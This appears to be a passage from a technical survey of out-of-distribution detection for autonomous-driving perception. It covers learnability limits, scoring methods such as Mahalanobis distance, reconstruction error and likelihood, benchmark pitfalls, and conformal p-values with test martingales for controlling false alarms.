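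Detection is therefore not learnable if every pair of distributions is possible. For the usual kinds of rule, it remains unlearnable even if the two distributions never overlap. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class of rules is the largest number of inputs that the rules can divide into accepted and flagged in every possible way. In ordinary supervised learning, a class with a finite VC dimension is learnable. Fang and colleagues prove that in out-of-distribution detection a finite VC dimension makes learning impossible if any two non-overlapping distributions may occur, each input is flagged by at least one rule, and there is no limit on how many inputs a rule can accept. Neural networks of a fixed size generally have a finite VC dimension, and the border between two distributions can be too intricate for any such network to represent.

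The problem remains even if the designer doesn't choose a threshold. Fang and colleagues prove similar theorems for AUROC, the probability that a random out-of-distribution input scores higher than a random in-distribution one.

Their positive results all restrict which training and OOD distributions can be paired. For instance, if there are only finitely many possible training distributions and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when each training distribution has a single rule that is nearly the best both on that distribution's inputs and on every OOD distribution that might be paired with it. A designer who relies on this condition must assume much of what they want to establish, that one rule can handle all the shifts.

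### How much data a guarantee requires

Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish two kinds of guarantee. In uniform learning, the designer can calculate in advance a number of examples large enough for every possible pair. In non-uniform learning, the algorithm stops by itself after finitely many examples and its rule probably meets the tolerance, but the number depends on the unknown pair and has no upper limit. With a non-uniform guarantee, a car maker would know that data collection will end, but not how long it will take.

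Even non-uniform learning is impossible if the only assumption is that the distributions don't overlap. In the proof, inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the training distribution either covers the whole interval evenly or leaves out a tiny gap that contains the OOD input. If the gap is small enough, a finite sample almost certainly looks the same either way. A detector that accepts the numbers between its samples will miss the OOD input, and one that flags them will raise false alarms on nearly everything. No learning method can keep its expected error on every such pair below α(1 − α), which is 25% when half the inputs are OOD. The example also disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues, because a class of rules with a VC dimension of only 1 contains a perfect rule for every pair in the example.

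Garov and Chaudhuri then added assumptions to see which ones would help.

| Assumption | Learnable at all | Sample size known in advance |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A gap of known width between the distributions | Yes | Yes, if the training inputs lie within a known diameter |
| No overlap, and one distribution has a density of known smoothness | Yes | Yes, if the training inputs lie within a known diameter |
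| No overlap, and the training inputs fill a convex region | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| The same, and the training distribution has a density | Yes | No |

If the region of ordinary inputs is convex, a detector can safely accept everything in the convex hull of its training samples. But if the region is a disc with nearly all the probability on its rim, the hull of any finite sample touches the rim at only finitely many points, so a detector that accepts only the hull flags almost every ordinary input.

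Their no-free-lunch theorem rules out uniform learning if the possible pairs can split arbitrarily large sets of inputs into in-distribution and OOD parts in every way, with any spread of probability within each part. For any sample size, the expected error on the worst pair is then at least min{α, (1 − α)/2}.

### A case with 2m possible inputs

A finite example shows where such a limit comes from. Suppose there are 2m possible scenes. A random half is in-distribution and the other half is OOD. Within each half, all scenes are equally likely. The designer knows this but not which scenes belong to which half. The training data contain n different in-distribution scenes.

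Suppose there are 2m possible scenes, m in-distribution and m OOD, and the training data contains n of the in-distribution ones. The detector can safely accept those n. Of the other 2m − n scenes, m − n are in-distribution and m are OOD, and the detector has no way to tell them apart. If it flags a random fraction r of these unseen scenes, it catches a fraction r of the OOD inputs. An in-distribution input is an unseen scene with probability 1 − n/m, so the false-alarm rate is r(1 − n/m). With m equal to a million and n equal to 1,000, the false-alarm rate is 99.9% of the detection rate, which is hardly better than chance.

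The total error is (1 − α) · r(1 − n/m) + α(1 − r). It changes linearly with r, so the best choice is to flag either all the unseen scenes or none of them, and the lowest error is

min{α, (1 − α)(1 − n/m)}.

When the training data contain half of the in-distribution scenes, this equals Garov and Chaudhuri's limit. Their proof uses nearly the same set-up, with 3N scenes, 2N of them in-distribution, and N examples.

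A detector that flags every unseen scene never misses an OOD input, but it needs enough training data to make false alarms rare. After N independent training draws, an in-distribution input is still unseen with probability about e^(−N/m). The running example allows one false alarm in 7.2 million frames, which requires N to be about 16m. The training data would have to contain nearly every in-distribution scene, many more than once. If the 2m scenes were the 10^20 combinations of scene parameters, that would take about 8 × 10^20 draws.

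This also limits the use of one of Fang and colleagues' positive results. They prove that a large enough neural network can learn to detect OOD inputs from any non-overlapping distribution if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera meets that condition because its pixels take finitely many values. But the guarantee covers distributions spread over a large share of all possible images, and for those the number of examples needed is impractically large, as in the 2m case.

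The example is harder than real detection in one respect, because its scenes are unrelated. In it, a training frame of a wet road provides no information about the same road a second later. Garov and Chaudhuri note that practical methods do reasonably well on benchmarks, and suspect that real data have helpful structure that the worst case lacks. They also propose studying average error instead of worst-case error, since no adversary picks the shifts in a benchmark. Theorems about average error would probably be more encouraging, but car makers would still lack a representative sample of shifts to average over.

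### Assumptions a sensor system can justify

The easiest assumption to turn into a detector is separation, which means that every OOD input lies more than a distance τ from every in-distribution one. The detector accepts an input within τ of a training example and flags everything else. Under this assumption it never misses an OOD input, and its false alarms become rarer as the examples accumulate. For d dimensions and training inputs within a diameter R, Garov and Chaudhuri show that (M/ε) · log(M/ε) examples are enough, where M = (2√d · R/τ)^d. With d = 20, R = 1 and τ = 0.1, M is about 10^39. The detector may need far fewer examples if the data occupy few dimensions, but the designer would have to show that they do.

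Separation is a reasonable assumption for some sensor faults, such as a covered lens or a dead camera, which produce frames unlike those of any normal road. But fog thickens gradually, and the first foggy frames are almost identical to clear ones. According to Fang and colleagues, it is an open question when detection is feasible for OOD inputs that resemble the training data. Unfamiliar scenes may be better separated from familiar ones in a trained network's embeddings than in raw pixels, but nothing guarantees that the network will place them far apart.

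The smoothness assumption replaces the gap with a limit on how abruptly a density f can change: |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C|x − y|^γ, with the constants C and γ known in advance. If the OOD density is smooth and is zero wherever the training distribution has inputs, it must stay small nearby, so a detector can accept a small region around each training example at little risk. Sensor noise makes smoothness plausible because it spreads every scene over many slightly different frames. However, the same noise tends to make the distributions overlap, which violates the condition that the OOD density is zero wherever the training distribution has inputs. An engineer could measure a camera's noise, but probably couldn't determine C and γ for all the scenes it might film.

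A vehicle can also use its live inputs, which are unlabelled but come from the new distribution. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, analyse two versions of a classifier that may abstain. The first, a PQ learner, may abstain on at most a share ε of training inputs, and may accept and misclassify at most a share ε of new inputs. It doesn't have to identify where an input came from, so it can accept wet frames from a new city if it labels them correctly. In the second, testable learning with distribution shift, the learner accepts or rejects the new distribution as a whole. Klivans and colleagues prove that, if the distributions are unrestricted, an efficient method for either version can be converted into an efficient method for the other.

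This changed goal avoids the impossibility theorems, but it requires the correct label for each input to stay the same, which excludes concept shift. Without assumptions about the training distribution, the computation is probably intractable even for rules with a flat boundary. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a method for such rules when the training data is Gaussian, but its running time grows roughly as d^(1/ε²), or about d^100 for a tolerance ε of 10%. The car also has to collect the new inputs first. A batch of 1,000 frames takes 50 seconds, during which the car travels 1,350 m.

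Assuming a restricted family of shifts is easier to justify when physics limits which shifts can occur. Engineers can model how a lens blurs, how pixels fail or how rain scatters a lidar pulse. With a model of q for each fault, they can use the likelihood ratio again. If the model is right, the resulting detector is the best possible for that fault, but Zhang and colleagues warn that it has less power against other shifts. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) similarly derives different detector features from different assumptions about the OOD distribution.

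Developers can also train the detector on examples of outliers. Fang and colleagues report that this works much better than training without them, but they consider the availability of such examples a strong assumption. The survey *From Pixel Understanding to Semantic Insight* notes that severe faults are often rare in sensor data and hard to define exhaustively.

The example outliers used in training don't have to match the real ones exactly. Lee and colleagues assume that developers can sample from a reference distribution D, such as a simulator's output, and that the real mixture D* of ordinary and OOD inputs satisfies D*(S) ≤ D(S)/σ for every set S of inputs. A class of rules can then be learned from ordinary and simulated examples if it has a finite VC dimension and contains the correct rule. If 1/σ is 100 and the simulator shows a flooded road in one frame in 10,000, the assumption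 allows floods in up to 1% of real frames. With the same σ, a sample of roughly 100 million times the VC dimension is certain to be large enough for an error of 1%.

If the simulator never produces a certain kind of scene, the inequality holds only if that kind of scene never occurs on the road. A manufacturer can check the assumption fairly well for sensor faults by spraying mud on a lens or unplugging a camera and recording the result. It has no comparable way to check that its simulator includes everything that might lie on a road.

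## How training data are turned into a score for each new input

Most detectors score a frame with a formula that engineers fit to the training data in advance. Cai and Koutsoukos divide the data into a proper training set, which determines the formula, and a calibration set of other ordinary frames, whose scores show what is normal. On the road, the monitor only has to score each new frame with the formula and compare the result with the calibration scores.

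Researchers usually compare scores by AUROC and FPR95. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that pass as ordinary when the threshold is set to pass 95% of ordinary inputs, so lower is better. That threshold flags the other 5% of ordinary frames, which would mean a false alarm every second in the running example's car, so a good FPR95 doesn't show that the alarm is usable in a car.

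### Distance in feature space

Distances between raw pixels mean little, because shifting a picture sideways by a few pixels changes nearly all of them. Detectors therefore tend to compare embeddings. Let φ(x) be the embedding of input x, and d the number of values in it. The nearest-neighbour score is the average distance to the k closest training examples:

s(x) = (1/k) · Σ ‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖.

The detector has to store the embedding of every training frame and search all of them for each new frame. With a million training frames and d = 1,024, the embeddings take up about 4 gigabytes of memory, and each search takes about a billion multiplications. Cai and Koutsoukos rule this method out for real vehicles because it requires storing the training set. Their view seems too pessimistic for a million embeddings, but the memory and computation needed grow with every frame the fleet adds.

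The Mahalanobis distance replaces the stored examples with a summary. Engineers compute the mean embedding μ_c of each class c and one covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary around their class means and how they vary together. The score is

s(x) = min over c of (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c).

The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ scales each deviation relative to the usual variation. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 10 and an unrelated feature has one of 0.1. A deviation of 1 adds 0.01 to the score for the first feature and 100 for the second. With 1,000 classes and 1,024 features, the detector stores about two million numbers and does about two million multiplications per frame, regardless of how many training frames were summarized.

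This summary is accurate only if the embeddings of each class form a Gaussian cloud and all the clouds have the same shape. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that many networks violate both conditions. They compared two networks that label ImageNet photographs with 87.1% and 84.5% accuracy. On NINCO, which contains photographs of objects outside ImageNet's classes, the FPR95 was 58.2% for the more accurate network and 31.3% for the other.

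They traced much of the difference to the length of the embeddings, which varied far more in the more accurate network than a Gaussian would allow. Short embeddings got low scores wherever the image came from. Black or single-colour images tend to produce weak activations and therefore short embeddings, so the detector often accepted them. On 17 artificial collections of very simple images, it failed on 5, 10 or 14, depending on the network. A covered camera lens, which should be one of the easiest faults to detect, produces a similar image.

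To fix this, Müller and Hein divide each embedding by its length before computing anything else. The same three networks then failed on none of the 17 collections. Over 44 networks and five OOD collections, the average FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. This is a clear improvement for one line of code, but the detector still accepts about a third of the OOD images.

### Reconstruction error and distance to a learned centre

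A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses an input x into a short code h, and the decoder tries to rebuild the input from the code. During training, engineers adjust both networks to maximise

E[log p(x | h)] − KL(q(h | x) ‖ p(h)).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. In the second, q(h | x) is the encoder's distribution over codes for this input, p(h) is a fixed distribution, usually a standard Gaussian, and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart they are. If x̂ is the reconstruction, the score is

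s(x) = ‖x − x̂‖².

The detector stores only the weights of the two networks and runs each network once per frame. It can also draw several codes for the same frame and score each reconstruction, as Cai and Koutsoukos do to make it more robust.

The method assumes that the networks will rebuild unfamiliar frames badly, but their training doesn't ensure this. Li and colleagues added noise to photographs of textures and had a model trained on ImageNet remove it. The model often rebuilt the textures accurately, although it had never trained on them. The method can also miss small objects. An object of 50 by 50 pixels fills 0.25% of a one-megapixel frame, so even if the error there is 100 times the usual level, the frame's total error rises by only about 25%. The ordinary difference in error between an empty road and a leafy street could easily hide that increase.

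Deep support vector data description (deep SVDD) trains a network for detection itself. The network φ, with weights W, has to map all n training inputs as close as possible to a fixed point c, by minimising

(1/n) · Σ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + (λ/2) · Σ ‖W^ℓ‖²,

where the second sum runs over the layers ℓ and keeps the weights small. The score is the distance ‖φ(x; W) − c‖. The detector stores the weights and the centre, and runs one network per frame.

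The network could minimise the first sum by mapping every input to c, which would make the score useless. A layer with a bias term, a constant added to its output, could do this by ignoring its input, so designers remove bias terms. They also avoid activation functions with an upper limit, because a neuron stuck at its limit acts as a constant. They usually set c to the average output of the untrained network on some training data. These precautions exclude the trivial solution, but training still encourages the network to discard differences among ordinary frames, so it may miss a strange frame that differs from them in the same ways.

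### Likelihood and typicality

A generative model estimates the density p(x) of the training distribution, which suggests the score

s(x) = −log p(x).

A normalising flow computes this density exactly. It is a reversible network g that turns inputs into Gaussian noise, and

log p(x) = log N(g(x); 0, I) + log |det J(x)|,

where N is the standard Gaussian density and the determinant of J, the matrix of g's derivatives, accounts for how much g stretches the space around x. Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images, provide only a bound on the likelihood.

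In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues and Choi and colleagues each reported that generative models could give unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than images like those in their training data. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) compiles figures in which the effect is still strong. For a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small pictures of animals and vehicles, the likelihood score has an AUROC of 0.091 on photographs of house numbers. This means the score ranks the house number as more ordinary than the animal or vehicle about 91% of the time. Computing the score takes 1,000 passes through the network. Reversing it wouldn't help in general, because for a model trained on faces, the score usually ranks CIFAR-10 pictures correctly as less ordinary than faces,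 with an AUROC of 0.814.

One explanation is that a distribution's density can be highest in a region where its samples almost never fall. For example, the density of a standard Gaussian in d dimensions is proportional to exp(−‖x‖²/2), so it is highest at the origin. The squared distance of a sample from the origin is the sum of d squared coordinates, each with mean 1 and variance 2. This sum has mean d and standard deviation √(2d), so for large d the distance itself is close to √d, with a standard deviation of about 0.7.

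For d = 3,072, nearly all samples lie between 53 and 58 from the origin, in a region called the typical set. The density at the origin is about 10^667 times that at a typical sample, yet the chance that a sample lands within half the typical distance of the origin is below 10^-424. The much larger volume farther out outweighs the lower density there.

Now suppose the OOD inputs follow a Gaussian with the same centre and a standard deviation of 0.8. They lie about 44 from the origin, where the training distribution almost never produces a sample but has a much higher density than at its own samples. A likelihood score would therefore rank practically every OOD input as more ordinary than every training input. Similarly, image models trained on photographs of animals may assign higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers, because those pictures are smoother and vary less.

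The squared Mahalanobis distance can fail for the same reason, because it is the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian up to a scale factor and an additive constant. If the embeddings were Gaussian, an ordinary image would score about d. An image whose embedding lay on a class mean would score zero, which no ordinary image does.

Zhang and colleagues doubt that typicality explains the image results. A perfect model of animals and vehicles would give an image of a house number zero density, so they attribute the failure to errors in the estimated density. Their objection is reasonable for house numbers but doesn't apply to a shift such as rain, which the training distribution also produces. Both problems could occur together, because nobody has a perfect model.

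A typicality score penalises a likelihood that is too high as well as one that is too low:

s(x) = |−log p(x) − H|,

where H is the average of −log p over the training data. In the comparison by Barkley and colleagues, a test of this kind reaches 0.870 on the house numbers but only 0.548 on CIFAR-100, a collection of similar pictures with other classes. Another version divides the squared length of the gradient of log p by the curvature of log p. For the standard Gaussian this ratio is ‖x‖²/d, which is about 1 for samples and 0 at the origin.

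Li and colleagues object that typicality depends on which property one measures. The average coordinate of a Gaussian sample is close to 0, so by that measure the origin is typical. The point whose coordinates all equal 1 lies at the typical distance from the origin, √d, but for d = 3,072 its average coordinate is about 55 standard deviations too high. A designer therefore still has to decide which properties matter.

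They also show that a better model of the training data can be a worse detector. Suppose ordinary inputs come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and OOD inputs from one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct model of the ordinary inputs gives −2 and 2 the same score, and its AUROC is 0.86. A model with its mean far below zero fits the data poorly, but it gives higher scores to larger numbers, which is the right order for this shift, and its AUROC is 0.92. Li and colleagues found the same effect with real embeddings. When they gradually replaced the estimated covariance matrix with one that ignored the data, the fit got worse but the detection of new classes improved.

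### Classifier confidence

A classifier computes a number f_k(x), called a logit, for each class k, and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k(x) = exp(f_k(x)) / Σ exp(f_j(x)).

The simplest confidence score is s(x) = 1 − max p_k(x). It requires no further training or storage and adds negligible computation per frame. The energy score, s(x) = −log Σ exp(f_k(x)), also depends on the size of the logits. In a classifier with two classes, logits of 2 and 1 give the same probabilities as logits of 12 and 11, 73% and 27%. The energy scores are −2.3 and −12.3, so the input with the smaller logits is rated as more unusual.

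A classifier's probabilities only compare the known classes with each other. Li and colleagues took 14 networks trained or fine-tuned to label ImageNet and tested them on three out-of-distribution collections. The simple confidence score had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, and the energy score and two similar scores also exceeded 60%.

The classifier's confidence was misleading in both directions. Some ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects, so the classifier is rightly unsure which label to give. When these were the in-distribution images, the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar classes was only about 0.6. The classifier also labeled pictures of stripes, which belong to no ImageNet class, as confidently as ordinary photographs.

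Ensembles estimate uncertainty from the disagreement between several networks. This disagreement partly reflects a lack of training data. Li and colleagues point out that it would vanish with unlimited ordinary data, even though out-of-distribution inputs would still exist. In their test with a related method, detection got worse as the training set grew.

### Records of neuron activations

A monitor can also record which internal states of the network are normal. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) record whether each neuron in a late layer is on (output above zero) or off for every correctly classified training image, and store these patterns separately for each class. A new image's score is the number of neurons in which its pattern differs from the closest stored pattern of its predicted class. The monitor gives a warning if the score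 exceeds a limit γ.

In a test with traffic signs, a monitor tracked the 21 most important neurons for the stop sign and flagged any activation pattern that differed from every stored pattern in more than γ neurons. With γ = 0 it flagged 32.9% of the validation images, and the network had misclassified only about a tenth of those. With γ = 3 it flagged 4.6%, and the network had misclassified more than half of those. But with γ = 3 the monitor also accepts 1,561 neighbours of each stored pattern, which training may never have produced. The choice of γ therefore has to balance false warnings against missed ones.

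In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) group the training embeddings of each class into clusters. For each cluster, they record the lowest and highest value of each neuron, which define the smallest box around the cluster. The monitor accepts an image if its embedding lies in a box of the predicted class. It therefore never rejects an image used to build the boxes.

Boxes ignore how neurons vary together. Suppose two neurons always have equal values between 0 and 1 during training. The box is then the whole square, and it accepts an image that produces 0 in one and 1 in the other, although nothing like it occurred in training. Dividing the data into more clusters makes the boxes tighter but leaves more gaps where ordinary images can fall. Henzinger and colleagues suggest running another detector in parallel to catch unfamiliar images inside the boxes.

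| Score | Prepared offline | Stored | Work per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | Embeddings of all N training frames | N × d numbers | N distances |
| Mahalanobis | Means of C classes, one covariance matrix | C × d + d² numbers | About as many multiplications |
| VAE reconstruction | Encoder and decoder | Their weights | One pass through each |
| Deep SVDD | One network and a centre | Weights and centre | One pass |
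| Likelihood | A generative model | Its weights | One pass (flow) to 1,000 (diffusion) |
| Confidence | Nothing beyond the classifier | Nothing further | A few operations per class |
| On-off patterns | Patterns of each class | A decision diagram, for up to about 200 neurons | At most one step per neuron |
| Boxes | Lowest and highest values per cluster | 2d numbers per box | At most two comparisons per neuron and box |

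Scores that use embeddings or activations also need a pass through the network that produces them. If the driving model already computes them, no extra pass is needed.

### The objection that these scores measure something else

A feature-based score measures how far an input's embedding is from the training embeddings, and a confidence score measures how unsure the classifier is about the label. Li and colleagues argue that better formulas won't solve the problem, because neither score measures whether the input came from another distribution.

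In their simplest example, a network learned to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy. When they showed it dogs, the embeddings almost entirely overlapped with those of the cats, because separating cats from airplanes and trucks doesn't require the features that distinguish a cat from a dog. The Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. No other formula could do much better with these embeddings, because they lack the information needed to tell dogs from cats.

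To see how much information larger networks retain, Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet and three OOD collections. For each pair of network and collection, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learned from both ordinary and OOD embeddings. On the harder collections, even the oracle couldn't separate the two kinds cleanly on new images. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, which is a little too strong, since a more flexible classifier might separate embeddings that a linear one cannot. Still, the oracle learned from OOD examples, which a real detector doesn't have.

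They then measured how much irrelevant features worsen detection with the Mahalanobis distance. They reduced the embeddings to between 32 and 256 combined features, using the OOD data to choose the best number. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, and in vision transformers, a widely used type of image network, it brought the AUROC nearly up to the oracle's. But the best features differed from one collection to the next, so a designer can't choose them without knowing what the OOD inputs will look like. For example, the 32 features that helped most with one set of new classes made the detector worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals.

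*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) compares the detection of artefacts that resemble the region an image model relies on with the detection of artefacts that don't. The nearest-neighbour score detected ink marks better when they resembled that region (AUROC 0.84) than when they didn't (0.62), the opposite of what one might expect. If the effect carries over to driving, a detector that uses the driving model's own features would be weakest on objects that look nothing like the regions that model relies on.

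The obvious response is to show the classifier examples of other things. In outlier exposure, engineers add a second term to the usual training loss:

loss = E_in[ℓ(f(x), y)] + α · E_out[ℓ(f(x′), u)].

Here ℓ is the classification loss, y is the correct label, x′ is an example from an outlier collection, and u gives every class the same probability. The network learns to make low-confidence predictions on the outliers. When Li and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, it improved detection for most collections of new classes, but not for handwritten digits, which were unlike the outliers. It also reduced the classifier's accuracy by over 10% on images with covariate shifts, such as blur or fog. This is a bad trade-off for a car, which should recognise a pedestrian in fog as well as detect the fog.

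Adding an "anything else" class has a similar limit. One network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It correctly rejected bottles and cans but couldn't reliably reject hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines.

### What pretrained features change

The dog example depends on a network that learned from only three classes. A network trained on a huge and varied collection of images has probably already learned to distinguish cats from dogs. Barkley and colleagues used such a network, DINOv3, with its weights unchanged, and fitted a Mahalanobis distance with a single mean to unlabelled in-distribution images. In their small-scale tests, they first reduced all images to the same low resolution so that the detector couldn't succeed by relying on differences in sharpness.

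With the largest version of DINOv3 tested, the average AUROC over six pairs of small-image collections was 0.991. The AUROC was 0.970 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, a pair on which many older methods had barely beaten chance. On harder collections of larger photographs, it was 0.908 for NINCO and 0.865 for SSB-hard, whose classes resemble ImageNet's more closely. The smallest version reached only 0.700 on NINCO and 0.714 on SSB-hard.

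The choice of formula mattered less as the network grew. Barkley and colleagues compared the Mahalanobis distance with a more elaborate score based on a small diffusion model. On the harder photographs, the average difference between them shrank from 0.093 with the smallest network to 0.005 with the largest. By contrast, *DUO* (2026), one of the newest detectors based on diffusion models, averages 0.835 on CIFAR and similar small-image pairs, compared with 0.794 for an earlier detector. For now, good features seem to improve detection more than an elaborate score does.

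Pretrained features do especially well in a driving test from *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025). Keser, Orhan and colleagues treated street scenes from the Cityscapes collection as ordinary, then compared scores computed from a network trained on those scenes with scores from a normalising flow fitted to the embeddings of Grounding DINO, a large pretrained object detector.

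| Score (AUROC) | Real road hazards | Inserted objects | Dense artificial fog | Artificial rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Gradient size | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Grounding DINO with flow | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The choice of pretrained network made a large difference. With DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, the detector accepted between 83% and 92% of frames with light artificial fog at the usual threshold. Even with Grounding DINO, the detector missed about a third of the frames from real rainy streets, though it caught raindrops on the lens almost perfectly.

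Keser and colleagues also used the score to filter pictures of Indian streets for a network trained on Cityscapes. Keeping only the most familiar quarter raised the network's segmentation score, a measure of how well it outlines objects, from 43.6 to 49.4. So the filter was somewhat useful for finding frames on which the network did badly, even though it used no information about that network.

These results partly address the objection by Li and colleagues. Pretraining supplies features that a classifier with a few classes would never learn, but the designer still doesn't know which of them will matter. In Li and colleagues' tests, even the largest DINOv2 network left an oracle error of more than 5% on new ImageNet-like classes, and existing scores performed much worse than the oracle.

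### What the benchmarks leave out

A pretrained network may already have seen the OOD images it is tested on. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a collection of 3.1 million images, warns that this can inflate detection results. Li and colleagues found a likely example, in which networks whose pretraining included the larger collection the OOD images came from were much better at detecting them, with almost no change in accuracy on ordinary images. A road hazard that is missing from the driving data but common on the internet may therefore be much easier to detect than one missing from both.

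Other benchmark flaws can make detectors look worse than they are. Müller and Hein note that most of the OOD collections in OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark, contain some images that belong to ImageNet's classes, so a detector that correctly accepts these images is marked wrong. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) traces an earlier report of poor detection to a class that was labeled OOD in the benchmark although its examples were in the data used to fit the detector.

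A good result may also fail to carry over to the next version of a model. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 networks that had the same architecture and training images but different training methods. No detector was best in every case. Detection improved with the network's accuracy up to the standard level of about 76%, then declined slightly as more advanced training methods raised accuracy further. Some of these methods push the embeddings closer together, so ordinary and OOD images overlap more. A car maker that retrains its driving model would therefore have to test the detector again. Krumpl and colleagues also tuned the detectors that have adjustable settings on a validation set with OOD examples, which may not be available for a detector used on the road.

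All these benchmarks consist of camera images judged one at a time, so their results provide little evidence about lidar or radar, or about shifts that build up over many frames. They also rarely measure performance at false-alarm rates as low as a vehicle needs. Suppose that the scores of ordinary and OOD frames follow two Gaussian curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.991, the curves are about 3.3 standard deviations apart. To limit false alarms to one in 7.2 million frames, as the car in the running example requires, the threshold must be about 5.1 standard deviations above the ordinary mean. Only about 4% of OOD frames would exceed that threshold, and with an AUROC of 0.865, only about one in 6,000 would.

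## How a stream of scores becomes an alarm with a controlled false-alarm rate

A threshold of 5.1 standard deviations is correct only if ordinary scores follow a Gaussian curve, and nobody knows whether real scores follow one that far from the mean. Conformal p-values avoid this assumption by using only the rank of a new frame's score among the scores of the ordinary frames in the calibration set.

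### From a score to a p-value

Suppose the calibration set contains n frames. The conformal p-value of a new frame with score s is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores that are at least s) / (n + 1).

If two of 99 calibration frames score at least as high as the new one, its p-value is 3/100. A small p-value means the frame is unusual.

The p-value is valid if the new frame is exchangeable with the calibration frames, meaning that the joint distribution of all the frames does not depend on their order. The new frame's score is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 scores, so it is among the k highest with probability k/(n + 1). Because p is at most k/(n + 1) only when the score is among the k highest, an ordinary frame gets a p-value of α or less with probability at most α. Ties can only raise p, which makes false alarms rarer. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues,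 2025) breaks ties at random, which makes the p-values of ordinary frames exactly uniform between 0 and 1.

The proof works for any score, good or bad, as long as engineers fix the formula before they use the calibration frames. In *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) warn against five detectors from a popular software library because those detectors do not score new inputs with a fixed formula.

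The 1 in the numerator counts the new frame itself. Cai and Koutsoukos leave it out and divide by n, so a frame that scores higher than every calibration image gets a p-value of 0. An ordinary frame should never get a p-value of 0, but under their formula it does with probability 1/(n + 1). With their 2,040 calibration images and 20 frames a second, this would happen about once every 102 seconds.

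### Judging one frame at a time

The car in the running example records 72,000 frames an hour, so a threshold of 1% per frame allows 720 false alarms an hour. Limiting false alarms to one per 100 hours requires a threshold of one in 7.2 million, or about 1.4 × 10^-7. With n calibration frames, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so no frame can reach this threshold unless n is at least about 7.2 million.

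One car would record 7.2 million scenes in 100 hours, but most would be near-copies of their neighbours. If the car meets an independent scene only every ten seconds, recording 7.2 million independent scenes would take 20,000 hours. Waymo's 4,488 cars could drive those hours in an afternoon, but the scenes would cover only that afternoon's conditions.

Even with enough calibration frames, the alarm would be insensitive, because it would sound only for a frame stranger than all of them. Suppose a shift moved every frame's score into the strangest 1% of ordinary scores and spread the scores evenly within that range. Each frame would have a 1 in 72,000 chance of setting off the alarm, so the car would drive for an hour on average before the alarm sounded.

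Another way to handle many tests is to limit the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. Hennhöfer and colleagues tried this on space shuttle sensor data. With a limit of 20%, 18% of the flagged readings were false alarms, and the method found 99% of the anomalies. The standard procedure needs all the p-values before it flags any, so it suits a nightly review of recordings better than live monitoring in a moving car. Versions for live streams exist, but they are more conservative.

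### Betting against "nothing has changed"

A test martingale pools evidence over many frames. It works like a gambler's stake, which starts at 1 and which each new p-value multiplies by

b(p) = 0.5 · p^(-0.5).

The bet is fair because b(p) = 0.5 · p^(-0.5) has an average of 1 over all p-values from 0 to 1. So if the p-values are independent and uniform, the gambler can't expect the stake to grow.

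A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the stake by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. Five frames in a row with p-values of 0.01 multiply the stake by 5^5 = 3,125, which is enough to pass a threshold of 1,000. At 20 frames a second, this takes a quarter of a second. A set of 99 calibration frames is enough to produce a p-value of 0.01. A single extreme frame can also set off the alarm, since a p-value of 1.4 × 10^-7 multiplies the stake by about 1,340.

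This bet belongs to a family called power martingales, which multiply the stake by ε · p^(ε − 1) for some ε between 0 and 1. With a smaller ε, the bet gains more on extremely small p-values but loses more on ordinary ones. Cai and Koutsoukos average the stakes over all values of ε instead of choosing one, and the result is still fair because an average of fair stakes is fair.

### Limiting the chance of any false alarm

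Ville's inequality, proved in 1939, gives the threshold its meaning. If M₁, M₂, … are the successive values of a fair stake that starts at 1 and never becomes negative, then for any c > 0

P(M_t ≥ c at any time t) ≤ 1/c.

Suppose the gambler stops as soon as the stake reaches 1,000. Fair bets keep the expected stake at 1, but it would exceed 1 if the gambler had more than a one in a thousand chance of reaching 1,000. A detector with a threshold of 1,000 therefore has at most a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm, no matter how long it runs.

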